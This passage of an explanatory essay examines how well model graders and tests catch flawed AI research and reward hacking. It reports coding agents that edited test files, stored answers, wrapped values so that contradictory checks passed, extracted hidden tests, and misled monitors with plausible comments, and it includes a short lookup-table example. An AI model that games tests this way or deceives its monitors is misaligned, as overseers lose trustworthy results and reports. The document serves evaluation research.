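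The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common leaks are. If 300 of the 1,000 projects leaked, 62% of the flags would be correct. If 100 leaked, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 22% to about 2.3% for 80% of the flags to be correct while the reviewer caught the same share of leaks.

### Newer models with access to the records

Models from 2026 are much better at comparing a report with its records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves its code, data and reasoning at every step. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the altered claims. Averaged over five different selections of claims to alter, its F1 was 0.965 when it had the records and 0.268 when it had only the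 report.

An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67, so a score of 0.268 probably means that the auditor flagged few claims when it had nothing to check them against. That would be sensible, and it again points to missing information.

Queen and colleagues altered the report and left the records correct, while Luo and colleagues altered the code and logs. The auditor's high score therefore applies to claims that contradict the records, like the mismatches in ResearchArena. It doesn't show that the auditor would catch a silent error, where the report and the records agree on a misleading number.

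The organisation of the records also mattered, and the same auditor model did worse with the records of two other agents. In one case, a report had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file for the true value. In another, a report had dropped a warning that the same validation set was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was in the records, scattered across several experiments. Since Queen and colleagues designed one of the three record formats, somebody else should repeat the comparison.

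An audit agent also found a leak that nobody had planted. While developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. The audit agent traced some cached predictions to that download and identified the round in which it happened, so the researchers could resume from an earlier checkpoint. A download leaves an entry in the records, unlike the random draws that caused The AI Scientist-v2's overlap.

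Human reviewers did badly with only the paper and code. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent to question. One of the first group's 21 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 14 of the second group's 33. Some of the other findings may have been real errors that nobody had planted. The groups were tiny, and we can't tell whether the records or the agent helped the second group. But the first group's result suggests that when a model grader misses errors, we shouldn't assume a hurried human with the same files would do better.

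The alterations in that test were specific false claims. Dong tested a more open task, in which the auditor read a short scientific program and had to say whether anything in it was seriously wrong. The programs came from SciCode, a benchmark of research problems with numeric tests written by scientists. A program counted as faulty if it failed these tests, which the auditor did not see. In the "any of eight" rows below, a program counts as flagged if the auditor objected in at least one of eight separate readings. The last column applies the rates to 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty.

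| Task description and readings | True-positive rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Precision at 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, any of eight | 87.7 | 68.7 | 12% |
| One step, any of eight | 72.8 | 36.0 | 18% |
| One step, one reading | 61.7 | 19.8 | 26% |

The top row has the highest true-positive rate but the least useful flags. Each program carried out one step of a larger problem, but the original description gave the whole problem as the task, so the auditor flagged correct programs for not solving all of it. Repeated readings caught more faults and also raised more false alarms. It would be accurate to report that the auditor catches 88% of faulty programs, but that figure alone would be of little use to a conference organiser. Some of SciCode's tests also reject correct solutions, so a few of the hits and misses may be mislabelled.

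Dong also found a case where a model caught a consistent error by reading. He put the same wrong number in the log, the results file and the report of 25 small results packages. A rule-based check that compared the files found nothing, because they all agreed. The model auditor flagged 23 of the 25 packages and gave a sound explanation for 21 of those. It worked out the answer from the code, for instance finding a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. A reader can do this when a program is small enough to calculate by hand, but not for a neural network trained over 50,000 steps.

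The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 packages meant to be clean. Eight of those flags identified real defects accidentally introduced when the packages were made, so a false-positive rate can partly reflect mistakes in building the test.

The auditor missed duplicates even when it could see the data. In a further study, it read tables of 120 rows, some with planted faults. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled. It did much better with faults that can be spotted using background knowledge, such as an atomic radius in the wrong unit. Duplicate photographs in the leaf dataset are like the duplicated rows, except that finding them would mean comparing 10,000 files instead of 120 rows.

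In a 2026 benchmark of flaws planted in nine research codebases, the best ROC-AUC was 0.77, better than guessing but far from reliable.

### Code that does something other than the paper describes

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested whether models can find discrepancies between a paper and its code. They collected 92 real discrepancies from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers, and had GPT-5 create another 543 by changing working code. In one real case, the paper described adjusting a network's values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezed both into the range from 0 to 1.

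One study gave 22 models a paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies between the two. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial ones, but it had also written them, so that figure may overstate its ability.

The 46.7% is not a catch rate for silent errors, because Baumgärtner and Gurevych left out ordinary bugs, which they considered independent of what the paper describes. They also left out wrong default settings if the user could choose the right ones when starting the program. The leaf paper's badly run baseline could fall under that exclusion.

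The hardest discrepancies to find were those closest to silent errors, where the code does something important that the paper never mentions, such as using only a subsample of the data. A grader can search the code for a step the paper describes, but to find an important omission it has to go through thousands of lines and decide which of the many unmentioned details matter. Longer inputs also lowered the scores.

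The models made few false claims. In a closer check of 20 papers, the researchers added the predictions they confirmed by hand to the known discrepancies, for a total of 129. GPT-5 found 66 of these and made 9 false claims, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 51%. The Gemini 2.5 Flash grader showed nearly the opposite pattern, missing few leaks but raising many false alarms. But all 20 papers had at least one known discrepancy, and the papers averaged more than six discrepancies each. The study included no papers known to match their code, so it can't give a false-positive rate.

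The models may also have seen well-known papers in training. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave them only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they did with both the paper and the code. Summaries of the paper in some code folders could also account for some of these finds. Most of the top models did worst on the most recent papers, which suggests they may do worse on new submissions.

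### Looking for leakage in the code

Searching code for specific kinds of leakage is a narrower task. The tool in *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) prompts a small language model with 66 separate questions about a file, such as whether it calculates averages from the test data before splitting. It can be tested on three types of leakage using human-labelled notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions.

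| Leakage | Share found (%) | Share of flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing the training and test data together | 100 | 65 |
| Using the same test data repeatedly | 18 | 80 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | – |

Preprocessing leakage is the easiest of the three to find by reading, because a single misplaced call is enough to show it. A reader has to follow the test set through the whole notebook to see that it has been used repeatedly. A model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a larger one might do better on the lower two rows.

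The same tool was 97.7% accurate on test files written for it, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged only 62% of its findings in code from 38 published papers to be correct. In the most serious category, which includes leakage, Claude judged 5 of 21 correct. These judgments are less certain than the notebook results because a language model made them, but the drop is still large enough to make scores on purpose-built examples a poor guide to performance on real research code.

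Some leaks can be caught without a language model. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) describes a 2024 program by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban that labels each piece of data in a notebook as training, test, full or unknown. The program carries the labels through every operation and raises an alarm if test data reaches a step that learns from data. This rule is well suited to errors like the leaf script's call to `imputer.fit_transform(all_rows)`. On 2,111 Kaggle notebooks, 93% of the program's alarms were correct.

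The program applies the same rule every time, so a fluent comment can't change its result. But it can trace only what the code does, so it would have missed the leak in the data that later civil-war papers took from Muchlinski and colleagues.

### Errors that are visible on the page

The fairest test for reviewers that see only the manuscript uses errors that can be detected from the manuscript alone. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 such errors from 83 papers in a benchmark called SPOT. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and each was serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched the list. The scoring counted any error outside the list as false, so the true precision could be somewhat higher, although Son and colleagues think unlisted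 real errors were rare.

Son and colleagues removed errors from SPOT that a reader could find only with outside data or code. That was reasonable for a test of reading, but it excludes most silent errors. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment.

Newer models do much better at finding mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. Google's tool, which uses Gemini to check a paper section by section and then combines the reports, found 26 (89.7%).

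Jayaram and colleagues print these figures beside o3's 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT's error types and comes from a stricter scoring method. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also suggest that a preprint server should run such a check on every submission. This test can't support that suggestion because they give no false-positive rate on sound papers, so we don't know how many false alarms somebody would have to deal with.

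Readers can check a proof from the page because it is supposed to include every step. Some experimental papers also include enough detail for a reader to find data leakage. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports that several models, given a published study of gesture recognition for rescue drones, all flagged its evaluation as unable to support the claim that the system works on people it has not seen before. Human reviewers had already reached the same conclusion. This case shows that leakage can be visible in a paper's text, but it doesn't measure how often the same models would object to a sound paper.

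### The code audits at Agents4Science

The studies so far relied on errors that somebody had planted or already knew about. The Agents4Science conference used artifact-reading review on real submissions, with three models reviewing each of the 253 complete submissions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini's by 2.73.

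These reviewers sometimes caught contradictions within a paper, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Claude Code separately audited the submitted code, but Bianchi and colleagues give no error rate for those audits.

The audit of *BadScientist*, the study of invented papers, lists seven "key red flags". Three are fair complaints that the submission lacked the raw results, the analysis scripts, and the data for setting the acceptance threshold.

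Three other red flags were not faults. One was that the configuration file contained no passwords for OpenAI's service, but people should leave passwords out when they share code. The other two were that the code contained instructions for deceiving reviewers and that it invented its results, but that was the purpose of the study. The audit acknowledges this in each case but still lists all three.

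The seventh, marked critical in the audit, was the false claim that the OpenAI models in the study did not exist. The audit is dated 14 October 2025 but describes OpenAI's public service "as of January 2025". OpenAI released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 that April and GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5 had reviewed every complete submission to the same conference. The auditor seems to have relied on out-of-date training data.

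The mistake affected the rest of the audit. Agents4Science's auditor judged the results unlikely to be reproducible, partly because of the model names, and advised reviewers to ask whether the names were typos or internal codenames.

A quick search would have prevented this false alarm. Outdated knowledge was also among the most common complaints from researchers who tried Google's Paper Assistant Tool, and Jayaram and colleagues say they fixed it with better search. Even a grader that can't run the submitted code could look up a model's name.

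## How does this compare with reward hacking of automated tests?

A well-written description can mislead a grader that can't run code, but it doesn't affect automated tests, because they run the program. These tests check only what the program does with a fixed list of inputs, though, so a program can pass by handling only those inputs correctly. This is a common form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a test or grader without doing the task it was meant to measure.

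### One task, hacked and leaked

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts leaf photographs into healthy and diseased, and the test consists of ten photographs with known labels. This program passes:

```python
answers = {"leaf_01.jpg": "healthy",
           "leaf_02.jpg": "diseased"}   # and the other eight

def classify(filename):
    return answers.get(filename, "healthy")
```

A classifier can game its test by looking up each file's name in a list of stored answers and returning "healthy" for any name that isn't there, without ever opening a photograph. It gets all ten test photographs right, but on 1,000 new ones, half of them diseased, it would get 50%. Anyone who reads the code can see the trick in seconds, but the test result is the same as a real classifier's would be.

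The earlier leaf program scored 82.8% on a test set that included copies of training photographs, but got only 60% of new photographs right. The program does use the photographs, and nothing in its paper reveals the problem, but testing it on a batch of new photographs would.

The two programs have much the same fault, since both store answers to questions that will come up again. The lookup table keeps them in a list that anyone can read, while the neural network keeps them in its weights, which look to a reader like a very long list of numbers. Testing on new inputs exposes the fault in both programs, but reading the code reliably exposes it only in the lookup table.

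| | Hacked test | Leak in manuscript-only review |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | What the program does with untested inputs | The code, data and logs behind the score |
| Is intent needed? | No, though many hacks target the test itself | No, and many leaks are accidents |
| Does it repeat reliably? | Yes, the same program normally passes the same test every time | The leak stays hidden from every reader of the paper, but the grade can change with the wording or the grader |
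| Direction of error | Accepts programs that handle only the tested cases, and rejects correct ones that differ from what the test expects | Accepts false results, and can mark down sound work that reports its limits |
| Trace | Stored answers or edited test files, in the code or the record of the agent's actions | None in the paper, and sometimes a line of code, a log entry or a duplicate file |
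| Repair | Hidden or new tests, protected test files, somebody to read the code | Access to the artifacts, and a run on fresh data |

It is hard to establish intent in either case, but researchers can identify a hack without knowing the intent. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had agents match orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. To label an episode, Kezendirane replays the agent's actions, undoes the manipulation and recalculates the score.

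In one illustration, three agents each handle three of six orders correctly and finish with a perfect score. One removed the other three orders, and putting them back cuts its score to 50%. Another marked three untouched orders as complete, and clearing those marks also cuts its score to 50%. The third attempted all six and made honest mistakes in three, so there is nothing to undo and its score stays at 100%. The method shows which agents manipulated the score, but it doesn't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

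### How often models hack tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted reward hacking by using coding tests that no model could pass honestly. They took two established sets of coding problems and changed the tests to contradict the written task, for instance by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so any program that passed had broken the instructions.

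Some models edited the test files anyway. Others rigged the program instead. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls and return a different answer on the second one.

When the tests contained one wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks made from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. It could pass these tests only by cheating, so it should cheat much less often on ordinary work.

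*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents mostly on contest problems that they could solve honestly. The agents could see the visible tests and edit the test files. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. GPT-5 stored answers to the tests in four of those nine problems, but in only one of the 145 with sound tests. The paper also cites an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which GPT-5 reward hacked in 18 of 789 attempts at longer software and research tasks.

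| Tasks | Hacked by GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|
| Real bug reports, one wrong value in the tests | 76 |
| Real bug reports, tests that contradict each other | 54 |
| Contest problems with faulty original tests | 44 |
| Contest problems, one wrong value in the tests | 2.9 |
| METR's software and research tasks | 2.3 |
| Contest problems with sound tests | 0.7 |

These rates are all for GPT-5, and they depend as much on the instructions as on the tasks. On contest problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the bug reports, giving it a way to hand the task to a human cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought hacking close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original problems.

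Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4, stored test answers in only 2.1% of the problems with sound tests, but in another 20.7% it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions. Such a program might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Whether this is a hack or a best effort depends on whether the agent admits to the shortcut.

A newer benchmark turns the idea of fresh inputs into a measurement. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for data files to an operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

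gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The leaky leaf program has a similar gap of 22.8 points. In SpecBench, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. On some of the largest tasks, it reached 100 points. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" consisted of stored outputs for the visible tests.

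Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems wrong. An agent that writes a database in which sorting and filtering work separately but fail together may simply have written a bad database. Kezendirane points out that most of the gap came from failures of this kind, and that deliberate exploits were rare. This also helps to explain why the two benchmarks' results for stronger models seem to conflict. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if the gap mainly measures skill. In ImpossibleBench, where even a skilled model can't pass honestly, the more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

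Rates also vary widely among other 2026 models. Kezendirane cites Thaman's RHB benchmark, in which 13 leading models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even a modest number of hacks can make a test result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

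| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR's standard method counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

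METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent set-up, though it notes that the prompts and task wording can affect the rate. The 11.3-hour figure is correct only if METR found all the cheating, since any attempt it missed would count as a success.

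METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Those scores may have the same problem if they come from automated tests, and METR doesn't say in its post how anyone checked them for cheating.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail a program that does exactly what the task required. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of coding ability from 2024. It consists of 500 problems that engineers selected from SWE-bench for quality. In each one, a model gets a bug report and changes the project's code, and the change passes only if it passes hidden tests from the project's own fix.

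OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). The tests for 49 of these required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need, and the tests for another 26 checked for features that the description never mentioned.

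In one problem, the model has to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. If a model writes a correct function but calls it `read_labels`, the tests crash before they check anything.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, where flawed tests are more likely. Across all 500 problems, the 82 make up 16.4%, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

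A test this strict can also favour a model whose training data included the answer, which is another case of data leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning linked the setting to the project's later release history. The same test would have failed a correct solution by a programmer who had never seen the official repair.

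OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed broken tasks among the rest.

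By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these passes may come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs. But the agent review found that fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, so at least 26 passes must have come from tasks with other faults. A model could have passed those by guessing well or by knowing the official repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

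### Catching hacks by reading

A lookup table is easy to spot in a short program. In EvilGenie, a model grader read each problem and the agent's final code, but not the tests. GPT-5 as the grader flagged 10 of 12 known hacks by Codex and Claude Code, and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 submissions. Both misses and two of the false alarms were on problems with faulty tests. People checked only the submissions that some detection method had flagged, so the 12 don't include any hack that escaped every method.

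Hidden tests were less useful for this purpose. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every hidden test. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to the model grader's results.

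Cheating is much harder to detect in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to identify it from full records of the agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems. On the bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%, and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In one of the misses, a plausible explanation misled the monitor, Claude Opus 4. The task was to stop the Django web framework from using the outdated setting names `db` and `passwd`, but the altered test required `db` to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave `db` priority and said that this preserved "backward compatibility" with older programs. The monitor accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task asked. A reassuring comment in a program can mislead a code judge in much the same way.

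Newer models have also struggled to detect reward hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 synthetic records of coding agents at work, 268 of which contained a hack. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Comparison probably helps because a hack stands out beside ordinary attempts. Detectors had more trouble with hacks that depend on what the task means than with those visible in the form of the code.

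The "detection rate" that Deshpande and colleagues report is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks found. Macro F1 is normally the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean records. On a set split almost evenly, flipping a coin would score about 50%, so the result for single records is no better than guessing. But a detector that flagged few records, most of them correctly, could also get such a score.

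It is also hard to tell a hack from an honest failure. Kezendirane tested several monitors by showing them the agent's actions and final report from each of 60 episodes of the order-matching task, including 14 attempted hacks and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Hacks caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict definition of manipulation | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, definition by effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
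| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, definition by effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

With the small Llama model, changing the prompt reduced missed hacks only by adding false alarms. The more capable Gemini model was better at distinguishing hacks from other episodes. The fixed rules did best, but they had a large advantage because they nearly matched the definition of a hack that Kezendirane used to label the episodes. With only 14 hacks, the difference between the models is uncertain.

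Monitors can also rely on the wrong clues. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Advani in which model judges had to spot agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. The judges relied on signs such as confident closing remarks and the number of actions, and often overlooked whether anything had changed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that current agents can't locate hacks well enough in records of research agents' work.

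### Combining tests with a reader

If tests and readers each miss some faults that the other would find, using both should work better than using either alone. The best-known evidence comes from *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which had a coding agent produce 26 candidate repairs for each problem in SWE-bench Verified and compared ways of choosing one.

The test-based method ran each repair against the project's existing tests and new tests written by another agent. The reading method used a model trained to predict whether a repair was correct from the task, the repair and the record of the agent's work. The hybrid method kept only the repairs with the highest reading scores, then ranked them by

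hybrid score = reading score + number of new tests passed

after filtering out repairs that did worse on the existing tests. The reading score lies between 0 and 1, so among the remaining repairs it mostly breaks ties. Suppose repair A passes eight new tests and has a reading score of 0.9, B passes eight and has 0.6, and C passes nine but has 0.1. If the method keeps the top two readings, it drops C and chooses A, with 8.9 against 8.6. Tests alone would have chosen C.

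| Way of choosing | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with no choice | 34.4 |
| Reading | 42.8 |
| Tests | 43.7 |
| Hybrid | 51.0 |
| A perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4 |

Reading added 8.4 points to the single-attempt score, tests added 9.3, and the hybrid added 16.6. The hybrid's gain is almost the sum of the other two, which is strong evidence that the methods helped on different problems. Jain and colleagues found a plausible reason: for most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests separated the best correct repairs from the best incorrect ones, so tests often ended in a tie that the reader could break. Some tests also passed incorrect repairs and failed correct ones, but filtering by reading score limited the damage.

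The reader's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it wasn't given the record of the agent's work. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on the agent's own comments, such as "Great! The fix works." That may be part of the reason, but the record also contains the output of commands that the agent ran. Like PaperBench's judge, the reader ran nothing itself but could see the results of someone else's runs. So the 42.8% doesn't show what a reader can do with code alone.

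SWE-bench Verified adds some doubt because it counts a repair as correct only if it passes hidden tests. A reader that preferred a correct repair with a function name the tests didn't expect would have lost a point. The models also date from early 2025, and the 7.3-point lead over tests alone corresponds to about 37 problems. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that readers should be measured on more than choosing among candidates. A reader should also classify single programs accurately and be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the programs it scores at 0.8 should be correct. These qualities matter when there is only one program to judge, or when the score serves as a reward in training.

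Later studies of hack detection give less support to combining methods. In EvilGenie, hidden tests added little to the language-model reader. In Kezendirane's study, the fixed rules alone caught 14 hacks with one false alarm, and adding Gemini changed neither number. A second method can't help much when the first already catches nearly everything. Combining methods helped in R2E-Gym on a harder problem, choosing among mostly honest attempts where the tests and the reader were both often wrong.

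Reading the files can still explain a score that tests leave ambiguous. Li and colleagues had an agent write benchmarks for other AI agents and improve them over several rounds. A high score could mean that the tasks were easy or that they gave away their answers. A model judge with access to the files found notes in one benchmark's evidence that revealed the correct verdicts. It also found that a source file meant to contain a textbook chapter was a copy of a university home page. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the judge would miss such problems.

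### When tests and reader fail together

The benefit of adding a reader depends on how it does with the faulty programs that have already passed the tests:

P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(reader misses | tests miss)

Suppose tests pass 20% of faulty programs and a reader accepts 30% of them. If the errors are independent, only 6% of faulty programs get past both. If the reader accepts every faulty program that passes the tests, 20% get past both, the same as with tests alone. Requiring both to approve also increases the share of correct programs rejected. If tests wrongly reject 10% of correct programs and the reader rejects 20%, together they reject 28%, again assuming independence.

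ImpossibleBench nearly measures the last term in the formula, because every cheating program given to its monitors had passed the tests. The monitors missed 11% to 14% of those programs on contest problems and 35% to 58% on the bug reports. The tests were deliberately wrong, so these figures don't apply to ordinary software. But they show that in a large project, a language-model reviewer may accept about half of the cheating that gets past the tests.

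Tests and a grader can fail together because they lack the same information. GPT-5's two misses as a grader in EvilGenie both involved a problem with an incorrect test case. A program written to satisfy that test would pass, and the grader, which never saw the test, could mistake its odd behaviour for an honest error. Showing the tests to the grader might have prevented the misses.

They can also fail to recognize the same hack. Kezendirane included a trick, adding unnecessary orders to the list and completing them, that neither the fixed rules nor the monitor's prompt mentioned. Completing two of four required orders gives a score of 50%, but adding and completing two extra orders raises it to four out of six, or 67%. Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately but classified the episode as an unfinished task. It flagged none of the first 5 episodes and none of 25 new ones, even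 with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

The weaker Llama model flagged all 25 new episodes and none of 25 honest ones that looked similar. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened. In the first five episodes, they usually described the agent removing orders when it had added some. When Kezendirane gave the model more structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest episodes. Its perfect result therefore seems to owe more to luck than to correctly identifying what the agent did.

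Both methods can also miss silent errors. If the leaf dataset already contained duplicate photographs when the project began, a test of the accuracy function would still pass, and a model grader that read all the code would find nothing wrong, because neither compares the photographs.

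## What happens when the grader's score selects or trains the work?

One flawed paper that gets past both the tests and a model grader does limited damage, but the damage grows when an agent makes many versions of its work and keeps the one with the highest score. Any error that raises a version's score makes that version more likely to be kept, so such errors are more common among the versions kept than among all the versions made.

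### The best of 20 versions

Suppose an agent makes 20 versions of the leaf classifier, and each has a 5% chance of an inflated result, perhaps because of duplicate photographs. Someone who picks a version at random gets an inflated one 5% of the time. If the grader always ranks inflated versions above sound ones, the winner is inflated whenever at least one of the 20 is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A grader with a weaker preference does less harm. If each inflated version is three times as likely to win as each sound one, the winner is inflated about 13% of the time, which is still more than double the original 5%.

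Checking every version before picking a winner helps, but adding more candidates can undo the benefit. With code and logs, the grader in Luo and colleagues' detection experiment caught 83% of the leaks. If a check that good removed the versions it flagged, each version would have a 0.85% chance of being inflated and getting through. If errors are independent and the grader still scores inflated results higher, the winner of 20 would be inflated about 16% of the time, and the winner of 200 about 82%.

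Real agents may produce inflated results more often than 5% of the time. Luo and colleagues gave the AI Scientist-v2 datasets in which they had randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, the system used a subsample or made up its own data, and four of those runs reported test accuracies of 97% to 100%. Those four scores would have beaten every valid one. If four in 20 runs produce such a score, someone who ran the system five times and kept the best result would end up with an inflated one about two-thirds of the time, though 20 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

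### Five candidates with swapped test scores

Luo and colleagues also tested whether research agents choose between their own experiments by test score. They took 20 projects from each of two systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. From each project they picked five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test score. Each system's internal grader then chose the best candidate.

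In a second condition, they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best. A grader that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before. Each condition had 200 trials, ten for each project, and the table gives the percentage of trials in which the grader chose each candidate.

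| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original condition, but chose it in 49% of trials when that candidate had the best test score. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The way the two systems choose may explain some of the difference. Agent Laboratory's grader scores each candidate separately, while the grader in the AI Scientist-v2 receives all five together and can easily compare their test scores.

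The graders in this experiment were selecting on the test set, even though no test example entered the training data. The version that happens to suit the test examples wins, and that luck raises its score, as in the earlier example of choosing between 20 leaf programs by test score.

The test score is real evidence of how well a program works, so using it doesn't always lead to a worse choice. An agent that only needs to pick the best program could reasonably consider both scores. But the winner's test score would then no longer be a fair measurement, and the agent would need fresh data to get one.

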